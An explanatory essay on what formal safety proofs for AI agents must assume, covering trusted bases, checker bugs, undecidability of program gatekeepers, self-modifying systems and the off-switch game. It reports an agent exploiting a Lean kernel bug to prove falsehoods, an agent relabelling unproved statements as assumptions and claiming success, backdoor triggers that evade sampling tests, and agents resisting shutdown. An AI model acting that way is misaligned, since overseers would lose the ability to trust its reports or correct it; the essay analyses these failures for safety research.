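# What proofs that an AI agent cannot get around a safety constraint have to assume

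## What such a proof says and what it takes for granted

A conditional safety proof is a mathematical argument that an AI agent will not break a stated rule, as long as certain conditions hold. An AI agent here means software, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions, such as sending messages, moving money or running other programs. The rule might be that the agent never spends more than its budget, or never prevents its owner from switching it off.

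The case for proof is that testers can try only some of an unlimited number of inputs and may miss a dangerous one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper in favour of mathematical guarantees for AI systems, point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for several months. A proof covers every case in a mathematical description, but only under conditions that the proof does not itself establish. Anyone who wants to rely on a proof has to examine those conditions closely.

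### The parts of a proof

The starting point is a model: a mathematical description of the agent, its surroundings and its operator, who is the person or group entitled to instruct, correct or switch off the agent. In terms of the model, the authors write down a safety constraint, a precise condition that the agent's behaviour must never break, or may break only with a stated small probability. They also list their premises. A premise is a condition that the theorem takes as given and does not prove, in the way that an engineer's figure for the load on a bridge takes the grade of the steel as given. The derivation is the chain of logical steps that leads from the premises to the constraint. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, writes the result as

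A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⊢ P

where each A is a premise, P is the property proved, ∧ means "and", and ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows from the left.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives an example in which a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The constraint has three clauses: the agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees; the passport goes only to the designated consulate; and every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Before the agent can book or send anything, it must supply a proof that the clauses will hold throughout that operation, and a separate program must check the proof. The theorem is that the clauses then hold at every moment of the contract, even if the agent is malicious.

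That conclusion rests on seven named premises. These include the assumptions that the checking program accepts only true statements, that the descriptions of the booking and mail tools cover everything those tools can do, and that the agent has no other way to act. The scheme is attractive because none of the premises concerns the agent's intentions.

The premises must also be consistent. Anything can be derived from contradictory premises, so a proof that rests on them is formally valid but worthless. The contradiction can be hard to spot. Gopinath gives an example in which the premises include a guarantee that the operator can always revoke the agent's authority and an interface rule that lets the agent remove every means of revoking it. Showing that the premises are consistent establishes only that some possible system satisfies them, and whether the deployed system does is a separate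 empirical question.

### Three ways a proved system can still fail

The derivation may contain a mistake. This used to be a serious worry with long proofs, but it is now a small one because authors can write the derivation in a formal language and have a program check every step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense proofs, since the checker rejects them and the model has to try again. AI systems now write many formal proofs.

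The checkers have had faults. Lean, the most prominent of these languages in current AI work, relies on a core program called the kernel, and in July 2026 the release notes of Lean (2026) reported a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, including false ones. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) lists other kernel bugs that Lean's developers fixed that year. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a falsehood in two separate ways. People are unlikely to find such bugs by accident, but an author who stands to gain from a false proof might look for them, and that author could be an untrusted AI system that writes its own safety proofs. A second, independently written checker helps, although the researcher who found the July bug also showed that one crafted proof could exploit flaws in two checkers at once.

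The constraint may differ from what people wanted. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *claimcheck* that a proof passes every check even if it proves something narrower than the author asked for. Philipp (2026) ran into this problem in *The Prover Is the Judge*, when he had AI agents write and verify a collection of security software. The proving tool accepted all 49,280 statements put to it, even though in one module the agent had swapped two inputs to the formula that produces encryption keys. The opening exchange with another computer still worked, but the first encrypted message failed. The proofs were valid, but nobody had written down the correct formula as something to prove.

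*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem in ordinary programming. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, write a formal specification for each of 500 real software issues and then prove its own code against it. Only 56% of the specifications passed an audit, and the usual fault was that they covered only part of the required behaviour. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the share of issues resolved rose from 85% to 95%. Better models will presumably write better specifications. But as the researchers say, no formal guarantee can tie a specification to an intention that exists only in ordinary language, so somebody has to read the specification and judge whether it matches the intention.

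Lastly, a premise may be false. By April 2026, ten AI agents had built a data-compression program in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which another AI agent fed the program 105 million malformed inputs. The verified code showed no memory errors, an excellent result for software of this type. The test did find two bugs, one in a file-reading component that nobody had verified and the other in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program runs on. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

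The runtime was part of the trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a proof to apply but that the proof does not check. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions for seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness. They include correct start-up code and hardware that nobody has tampered with. Some trusted base always remains, if only because a proof is about a model of how the program runs. According to *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, the proof carries over to the deployed system only if that system can do nothing that the model cannot, and this is a claim about the physical world that mathematics cannot settle.

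AI-written proofs have made faulty derivations rare but have done much less to prevent wrong constraints and false premises, so more of the risk now lies in the constraints and premises. Such proofs can even add premises. In one of Philipp's early runs, a human reviewer noticed that the agent had marked some of the required statements as assumptions because it could not prove them, and had then reported success.

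### The premises that recur

Six premises turn up again and again in proofs about AI agents, under various names.

| Premise | What the proof takes as given | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability | The model contains the quantities that define the constraint, and a real signal tracks them with known error | Police can enforce a speed limit if they have a radar gun of known accuracy |
| Manipulation bound | The agent can move the operator's beliefs or choices only so far by what it says or does | A shopper gives the salesman five minutes and carries only 50 euros |
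| Weight integrity | The numbers that make up the running model, its weights, are the ones the proof is about | A crash-test rating covers the car as built, and lapses if the owner rebuilds the chassis |
| Operator integrity | The operator is the rightful one and acts in good faith, and nobody has coerced or impersonated them | A bank that obeys every signed order protects its customer until someone forges the signature |
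| Complete mediation | Every effect the agent can have on the world passes through the checked interface | A ticket barrier stops fare-dodgers if the station has no side gate |
| Realizability | The true description of the world is among the hypotheses the system considers | A detective with a list of five suspects will not catch a sixth person |

Measurability covers two requirements, and a system can meet one without the other. The first is mathematical. Only events have probabilities, and an event is a set of outcomes that can be distinguished in the model from all other outcomes. The travel agent's model contains payments, recipients and hotel ratings, so "spending exceeds 2,000 euros" is an event and can have a probability. "The family has a miserable holiday" is not an event in that model, because no combination of payments, recipients and ratings determines whether it happened, so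 a theorem about the model cannot bound its probability.

The other, empirical requirement is that some real signal tracks the event with an error of known size. Suppose the payment log can lag behind the true charges by up to 50 euros. A proof that the log never passes 2,000 then shows only that real spending never passes 2,050, so a family that cannot afford more than 2,000 should set the limit on the log at 1,950. If nobody knows how far the log can lag, no limit on the log can guarantee that spending stays within 2,000. The hotel rating is a harder case. "Recorded rating of at least 7" is a valid event in the model, and the checking program can enforce it. But the rating comes from an AI model that looks at photos and reviews, and Ciliberto and colleagues concede that a hotel could write its description to win a high mark without being a pleasant place to stay. The proof would still hold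 for the recorded rating, but it would not show that the hotel is pleasant.

They split the link between the record and the world into two conditions. Fidelity means that the record stays true of the world as events unfold. Adequacy means that any world matching a compliant record is safe. Fidelity depends on the exact content of the record. For example, "this is the price" can become false within a second, but "the service reported this price at noon" stays true whatever the market does next.

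Gopinath observes that engineers may be able to monitor premises about sensor error, response times and permissions while a system runs, but that premises about human motives may be hard to verify directly. If so, operator integrity is among the weakest points in any proof that uses it, and the manipulation bound is probably not much better, because it also depends on people's mental states. Even when a premise can be monitored, checking that it held at noon does not show that it held throughout an action that began a moment later, which matters if the action is irreversible.

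### What happens when a premise weakens

A conclusion can still hold when one of its premises is false. To see how the false premise affects it, one can replace that premise with a weaker one and check what is still provable. There are four possible outcomes.

A proof's conclusion may still hold when one of its assumptions fails. The travel-contract theorem assumes that the agent can interact with the outside world only through the checked tools. Ciliberto and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough. The agent may have direct access to, say, a shared record, as long as the tool descriptions already allow for everything it could do there and the clauses hold whatever it does.

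Often the conclusion weakens in proportion to the error in the premise. With the lagging payment log, an error of 50 euros weakened the guarantee by 50 euros. Probabilities can behave in the same way. *AI Harness* (2026), a paper on certifying agents built on large general-purpose models, considers a premise that has a small probability of failing at each step the agent takes. The chance that it has failed at least once is at most the sum of the chances at each step, whether or not the failures are independent. If the chance is one in a thousand per step, this upper bound is 1% after ten steps and 10% after a hundred.

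Over enough steps, the same sum gives a vacuous bound, meaning one that is true but rules nothing out. After 3,000 steps, which an agent acting once a second completes in under an hour, the sum shows only that the probability of failure is at most 3, and no probability can exceed 1. The system may still be safe at that point, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think so.

The worst case is reversal, where weakening the premise lets one prove the opposite. For example, an agent might always take the cheapest way to keep a factory's smoke gauge below the legal limit. If nobody can tamper with the gauge, and a 10,000-euro filter is the only other way to lower the reading, the agent fits the filter and the air stays clean. Without the premise about tampering, and with a cover for the gauge costing ten euros, the same reasoning shows that the agent will cover the gauge and let the smoke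 out. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar worry about systems that learn from human approval, which could get the highest score by taking control of whatever produces it. A more capable agent might still behave well when a bound is vacuous, but in a reversed case more capability makes the violation more certain.

### Five premises, each with a 1% chance of being false

Suppose a proof shows that an agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking its constraint if five premises all hold, and that each premise, on the best evidence available, has a 1% chance of being false. How likely is the agent to break the constraint?

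Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula that answers this. They were writing about risks such as asteroid impacts and particle colliders, where experts quote tiny probabilities that are correct only if the argument behind them is sound. Let X be the violation, and let A be the event that all five premises hold. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

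where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. The proof supplies P(X | A), which is at most 0.000001. It supplies nothing about P(X | not A), so the only safe value to put there is 1. The chance that at least one premise is false is at most 5 × 1% = 5%, and if the five doubts are independent it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The total is therefore at most 0.000001 + 0.05, which is 5.0001%.

Almost none of that figure comes from the theorem. Improving the proof a thousandfold, to one in a billion, would lower the bound only from 5.0001% to 5.0000001%, while cutting the doubt about a single premise from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to about 4.1%.

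The chance that at least one premise is false is at most 5%. If the premises are either all true or all false, it is only 1%. The premises are probably linked to some extent, since an agent with an unguarded way into a mailbox can also falsify the mailbox's record. A false premise also need not lead to disaster. Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure but still small.

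It would be unwise to use their second number for an AI agent, because an agent, unlike an asteroid, may look for the flaw in the argument. Ciliberto and colleagues remark that an agent that pursues a goal as hard as it can within its written limits will tend to push exactly where those limits differ from the intended protection. For a capable agent with a reason to break the constraint, P(X | not A) could be close to 1.

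These doubts are also hard to reduce. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did similar arithmetic for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. For a fragment with only seven components, they found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part, which they expected to be very hard to reach. A claim of one in a million is far more demanding. Even to keep the overall risk within two in a million, each of the five premises in the example could have at most a one-in-five-million chance of being false. It is hard to imagine evidence that strong about an operator's honesty.

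A second argument for safety can help if it rests on different premises. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, and those chances are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. If both depend on the same doubtful premise, that chance can be as high as 5%, in which case the second argument adds no assurance.

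## The gatekeeper who must judge any program: why some premise is always needed

Most of the risk comes from doubtful premises, so the ideal guarantee would assume nothing about the agent. A universal gatekeeper would come close. It would read the code of any program an AI agent writes and correctly decide whether the program may run, regardless of which agent wrote it or why. Results from the 1930s rule out such a gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what these results mean for AI agents and what a gatekeeper can still do.

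In the main example, a program must never open a safe, where "open the safe" stands for one specific forbidden instruction. The gatekeeper uses a rulebook to decide which programs to clear. The rulebook must be checkable, meaning that every program it clears has a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a mechanical test can verify in finite time. A Lean proof is one example. Finding a certificate may take arbitrarily long. A rulebook is sound if it never clears an unsafe program.

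### Why no rulebook clears every safe program

The argument starts from Alan Turing's halting problem. No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, then loops forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way.

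So no rulebook can certify every program that runs forever. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. If every program that runs forever had a certificate, one could run any program while searching for its certificate, and eventually either the program would stop or the search would find the certificate. That procedure would be the predictor that Turing ruled out.

Any program that searches for the solution to a puzzle and stops when it finds one can become part of a larger program that solves the puzzle and then opens the safe. The larger program is safe exactly when the search runs forever, which happens when the puzzle has no solution. A sound rulebook that cleared every safe program would therefore certify every endless search, which is impossible. Better theorem-proving AI does not help, because in any fixed proof system that proves only true statements, some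 safe programs have no safety proof.

One example is a program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. It goes through 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds a number that is not such a sum. The code is short and easy to read, but the program is safe only if the conjecture is true, and Pérez-Acle still listed the conjecture as an open problem in November 2026. The program passed every test of up to a million steps. The same method caught, at step 1,001, a program included as a control and built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million.

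A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would clear that program but would not solve the gatekeeper's general problem. For any sound rulebook, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, it would have cleared a program that opens the safe. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the program never opens the safe. The program is safe but uncleared. It is as long as the rulebook's own checking code plus a roughly fixed amount. Pérez-Acle built it for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and each time the added code was about 940 characters.

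### What a finite record can settle

Unsafe programs are easier to identify than safe ones. If a program opens the safe at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is a certificate that the program is unsafe, and anyone can verify it by running the program that far. A gatekeeper who watches for long enough will catch every violation of a prohibition, but however long the gatekeeper watches, some safe programs will remain uncleared.

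Some requirements are worse, because neither compliance nor violation has a complete set of certificates. Confidentiality is one example. Suppose a program holds a secret that is either 0 or 1, and its published report must be the same in both cases. If the program searches for a puzzle's solution and publishes the secret once it finds one, it complies only if the puzzle has no solution, so no rulebook can certify all compliant programs. A rulebook can't certify all violations either. Suppose another program publishes "0" at once when the secret is 0, but when the secret is 1 it publishes "0" only after solving a puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, the second report stays blank forever, so the reports differ and the program violates the requirement. But an observer who sees a blank report can never be sure that "0" won't appear later.

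This result assumes that the observer ignores timing. An observer with a clock would see the two runs differ at some step, and that step would be a certificate of the leak.

A finite record also cannot prove or disprove responsiveness, the requirement that every customer eventually gets an answer. The record covers only finitely many customers, and a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow.

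Pérez-Acle proves a general rule behind these cases. For requirements about visible behaviour, a rulebook can certify all compliant programs only if some finite record of events establishes compliance and nothing the program does later can undo it. "The program publishes a signed statement before it acts" has this form. Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to prefer such wording, but many important constraints cannot be worded that way. "No payment without approval" is a prohibition however one phrases it, because the next payment may be the one that lacks approval.

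### The ways out and their costs

A time limit makes the question decidable. A gatekeeper can find out whether a program opens the safe within its first T steps by running it in isolation for T steps. Even if it reads the code instead, a gatekeeper that is always right must take about T steps on some programs, up to a constant factor. A program can run the gatekeeper on the program's own code, then open the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and do nothing if it is "forbidden". Any verdict on such a program that arrives well before the limit is wrong.

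Pérez-Acle ran eight gatekeepers against contrary programs written for each, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the whole run was right every time, while the other seven, including one that simulated half the run, were always wrong.

The same argument answers the objection that real computers are finite and so checkable in principle. A machine with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and in the worst case a checker needs roughly that many steps.

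A gatekeeper can also use an approved list instead of judging every program. The list must include every program the gatekeeper is obliged to admit and no forbidden ones, but it may include or leave out any other safe program. Such a list can be very simple. For example, programs that load a number and return it are all safe and are easy to recognize from their code. However, a gatekeeper that relies on a simple list rejects some safe programs. In a complete survey of tiny finite machines, Pérez-Acle tried a very crude list, which admits a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The list admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

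Engineers already use these methods. Each of them replaces the impossible guarantee with one that rests on a premise.

| Way out | Example in use | Cost | Premise it brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Ethereum caps the computation in each transaction | In the worst case, a check takes about as long as the run | Something reliably stops the program at the limit |
| Approved list | The Linux kernel loads certain extensions only if its eBPF verifier can prove them safe | Some safe programs never run | Nothing off the list can run |
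| Interception | A monitor blocks the forbidden operation when a program attempts it | A program may stop halfway through its task | Every route to the operation passes through the monitor |

### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

The theorems describe the worst case. To see what happens with ordinary programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random ones, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Simple tests ran each program for a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 4,096, and cleared it if nothing bad had happened by then. The study determined the true answers only from conclusive evidence, such as a program halting or returning to an earlier state, and left out programs that such evidence could not settle.

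About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost at once. Among the longest unsafe programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

Running the confidentiality test for longer did not remove one error. The test wrongly rejected 5,433 compliant programs at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds, so one report was always longer when the test stopped.

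The obstacle is therefore rare among random programs, but certain when someone writes a program to defeat a particular gatekeeper. Neither result gives a failure rate for real AI agents, whose programs are not random strings of instructions. It matters more whether an agent has a reason to defeat its gatekeeper and knows how the gatekeeper works.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues introduced the puzzle-and-safe construction in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. They then assume that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, could simulate any program on any input and that its programming language includes an instruction that harms humans. They conclude that containing a superintelligence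 is impossible.

The impossibility result depends on a strict definition of containment, in which the control must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem does not rule out a control that blocks all harmful runs and some harmless ones too. It also does not rule out intercepting a harmful act as it happens, since it concerns only prediction from the program and its input. A monitor could block harm to humans if that harm were a single instruction, but people come to harm through ordinary actions such as sending a message or placing an order, and no monitor can recognise harm by the type of action alone. This measurability problem would remain even if the halting problem had a solution.

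Alfonseca and colleagues respond to the objection that designers could restrict the programs they allow. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas people would want a superintelligence to take in the state of the world and help with epidemics and poverty. But a designer can restrict the agent's actions without restricting its reasoning, as the travel contract of Ciliberto and colleagues does. The proof then covers only harms that the checker can describe in terms of bookings and messages.

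### Systems that rewrite themselves

A gatekeeper might clear a system that later changes its own code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, represents such changes by a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. The paper proves that, for certain rules and safety properties, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same safety status. The proof uses Rice's theorem of 1953, a generalisation of the halting problem. By that theorem, an algorithm can decide a property of what programs compute only if all programs have it or none do.

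The theorem covers both safe and unsafe programs, so it does not support the paper's further conclusion that no algorithm can take a system already known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rule that produces its successor deletes all but one of its answers. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so a checker that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The theorem also counts a program that does nothing as unsafe, which does not suit a constraint that only prohibits actions.

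For prohibitions, the conclusion is still correct, as a variant of the safe example proves. In this variant, the program is "solve this puzzle, then print 'ready'", and a rule replaces printing "ready" with opening the safe. The original program is obviously safe because it contains no instruction to open anything, but the changed program is safe only if the puzzle has no solution. So even for programs that are obviously safe now, no algorithm can always tell whether this change will keep them safe.

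Nobody has to permit such a change, though. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem can stop applying if designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, which limits the system's capacity for self-improvement. A system could also adopt only changes that come with a safety proof. The paper's broader claim, that certification can last only if the system has stopped changing in substance, is therefore too strong.

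Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study a gate that should accept an update exactly when it makes the system better. They construct an update that is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, so no such gate can exist. A gate can avoid accepting bad updates by rejecting everything, but no gate can avoid them all and also accept every real improvement. A gate that tests a finite list of updates for a limited number of steps can find one that raises the test score whenever the list contains one. But Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which the test score rises every round while true quality falls.

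Errors also add up over repeated updates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires that the gate's chances of accepting a dangerous update have a finite sum over all rounds, and that the gate never stop accepting useful updates. A gate with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error in every round fails this condition, because the sum grows without limit. If the chance starts at one in a thousand and halves each round, the sum never exceeds two in a thousand, but the gate must keep getting more accurate without becoming so strict that improvement stops.

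### An agent altered by an attacker

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent with a five-part goal that makes it accept correction, then asks what an overseer can establish after an attacker has overwritten that goal. Proposition 4 shows that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever resisting correction. The proof again uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program stops.

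The remaining options are to restrict the class of agents, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of detection and response. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict the class and so turns to statistical guarantees over a finite horizon, examining only the first H steps of the agent's behaviour. According to Proposition 5, a fast randomised test can decide whether the chance of a violation within those steps is exactly zero.

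The proof does not establish this. The test simulates many runs, adds noise for privacy, and declares the agent safe if the estimated violation rate is below one quarter. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass. Sampling can distinguish a rate of zero from a rate above a chosen threshold, but not from every positive rate. Suppose the agent tosses 40 coins and misbehaves only if all of them land heads. Its violation rate is about one in a trillion, and 3,000 runs would have roughly a three-in-a-billion chance of including a violation.

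A cleverer fast test probably does not exist either. An agent could choose random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if those values make the formula true. Its violation rate would then be zero exactly when no values make the formula true. Checking this is a coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method, even a randomised one, exists for such problems. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) also puts exact safety verification in this class.

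Clean test runs do support a weaker claim. If each run independently has a chance p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

as the highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. So 3,000 clean runs put the violation rate below 0.1%, and a claim of one in a million needs about three million. Even 0.1% may be too high for an agent in heavy use. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand uses is about 63%.

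This rule also has premises, namely that the runs are independent and that they resemble real use. An attacker who has altered the agent can break that resemblance, for example by making the agent misbehave only after step H or only when it receives a secret phrase. The statistical guarantee is therefore weakest when an attacker has altered the agent, which is the situation Nayebi proposes it for.

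### Why safety proofs are still possible

These theorems show that every sound gatekeeper fails to clear some safe program. They do not show that a single program defeats every gatekeeper, or that nobody can ever prove an AI system safe, which is a common misreading. For example, anyone who accepts that the rulebook is sound can prove in a few lines that the program that searches for its own certificate is safe, and can then add it to the rulebook. A gatekeeper using the enlarged rulebook will clear that program but fail to clear a different safe one.

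Designers do not have to judge arbitrary programs, either. They can write a program and its proof together and revise both until the proof succeeds, as the developers of seL4 did. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but point out that designers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. They also want a guarantee that every such system will halt.

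Gumbau Mezquita replies that a check of one finite machine does not cover every finite machine it might turn itself into. That is a good argument against unrestricted self-modification, but it does not affect a proof about a machine that never modifies itself. A more practical difficulty is that today's language models get their behaviour from training and are not built from operations already proved safe. Restricting the actions of such models is easier than restricting the models themselves.

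Whichever of the two the designers restrict, the proof assumes that the restriction holds, so somebody has to enforce it. If an attacker can replace the agent's code or find a way to act that bypasses the checker, the theorem no longer covers the system.

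## The off-switch game: an operator who knows better than the agent

Enforcing restrictions from outside would matter less if the agent had its own reason to let people stop it. Most goals give it a reason to resist, because it can't achieve them once it is switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, proves that an agent will leave its off switch alone under two main premises. The agent must be unsure what the human wants, and the human must choose well when asked.

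### Why an uncertain agent waits

The agent is considering one action. It can take the action immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the agent has only a probability for each possible value of U. The agent's goal is to get the human as much value as possible.

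A rational human allows the action if U is positive and blocks it if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the agent the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, while acting gives the plain average and switching off gives 0. In symbols, with E for the average,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so waiting is never worse than the better of the other two moves. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision works like a free piece of information about whether U is positive. A lightning strike that disabled the agent would carry no such information, so the agent would still have a reason to avoid lightning.

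Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 20p − 10 on average, and waiting for a perfect human is worth 10p. An agent that is 60% sure the action is good expects 2 from acting and 6 from waiting. An agent that is 95% sure expects 9 from acting and 9.5 from waiting, so waiting gains it only half a point. If asking used human time valued at more than that, the agent would do better to act without asking.

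### How much human error the agent tolerates

Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

which is more than 20p − 10 only if e is below 1 − p. The agent that is 60% sure tolerates a human who errs up to 40% of the time. The agent that is 95% sure tolerates only 5%. Since 1 − p is the chance that acting would be a mistake, the agent waits only for a human who is wrong less often than it expects to be itself. (Below 50% confidence, the agent's alternative is to switch itself off, and waiting beats that if e is below p.)

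An agent that is certain of the human's goal will defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an agent sometimes should not defer, and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. This exception is sensible when the car's designers decide who counts as a toddler, but more worrying when the agent decides, because a sufficiently confident agent will also refuse to defer to competent adults.

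Designers cannot avoid this problem by making the agent as unsure as possible. In the same paper's simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the result to any belief the agent might hold and any pattern of human error. Only five numbers matter: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it is not, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. Waiting beats acting when

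P(bad) × P(human blocks it, if bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(human blocks it, if good) × average gain

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit the human gives up. Greater potential harm therefore favours waiting. If a bad action does 100 units of harm instead of 10, the agent that is 95% sure tolerates an error rate of about 34%, up from 5%.

The formula also shows that only wrongly blocked actions give the agent a reason to bypass the human. An operator who approves everything unread never blocks a good action, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. But that operator also approves every harmful action, so the switch protects nobody even if the agent always defers. A proof that an agent waits therefore has to come with separate evidence that the operator catches mistakes.

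### When the agent is wrong about what people want

So far the agent's probabilities have been sound, which requires realizability, meaning that the human's true goal is among those the agent considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when a programming error breaks this assumption. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, an agent learns a person's goal from what the person does.

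In Carey's game, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. The two cases are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. In 10% of agents, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign in the formula for the human's goal, so the agent values the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty agent still learns from the human's orders, but it believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no order can change its choice.

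The human orders the agent to shut down, but it carries on. This leads to a payoff of −50 in 5% of games. Even if every other game had the maximum payoff of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, so the agent isn't worth running whatever strategy the human uses.

Carey then tries some repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order | The human can earn 0.9 on average, unless the faulty agent can avoid the place where the button works |
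| Pay the agent a large reward for shutting down | Sound agents shut down too, and the human gains nothing |
| Pay it exactly what it expected to earn by continuing | It accepts shutdown if avoiding the button costs it something, and avoids the button if there is even a trivial gain in doing so |

He concludes that designers should aim for an agent that has no incentive to remove its shutdown module, and that the module should be small, simple enough to verify, and able to work even when the rest of the agent is badly wrong. That would be a much weaker assumption than a correct model of everything people value. But it also requires complete mediation, because the module is useless if the agent can act without going through it.

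Carey's argument covers any serious mistake in the agent's model of people, not just sign errors, and designers who have to approximate human values will probably make such mistakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might value it but not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the agent in their game can learn about the goal only from the human's decision, and that if it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

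### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, which is unrealistic when the agent has just read ten thousand files on the human's behalf. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation. It keeps the other premises: a rational human, a shared payoff, a single round and no penalty for asking.

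In one of their examples, an agent has some code that may delete unwanted files from the human's computer. The computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the code is of type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely. The agent sees only the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
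| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human knows only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. In the best joint plan, the agent always asks and the human agrees only on version 2.0. This plan earns 3 in two of the six cases, an average of 1.

Now suppose the human is better informed and learns the full version number. If the agent still always asked, the best average would be 7/6. The pair can do better if the agent defers less, running type A code without asking and asking only about type B. A human who receives a question then knows that the code is type B, and blocks it only on version 1.0. The code runs in every case except the one worth −5, for an average of 4/3.

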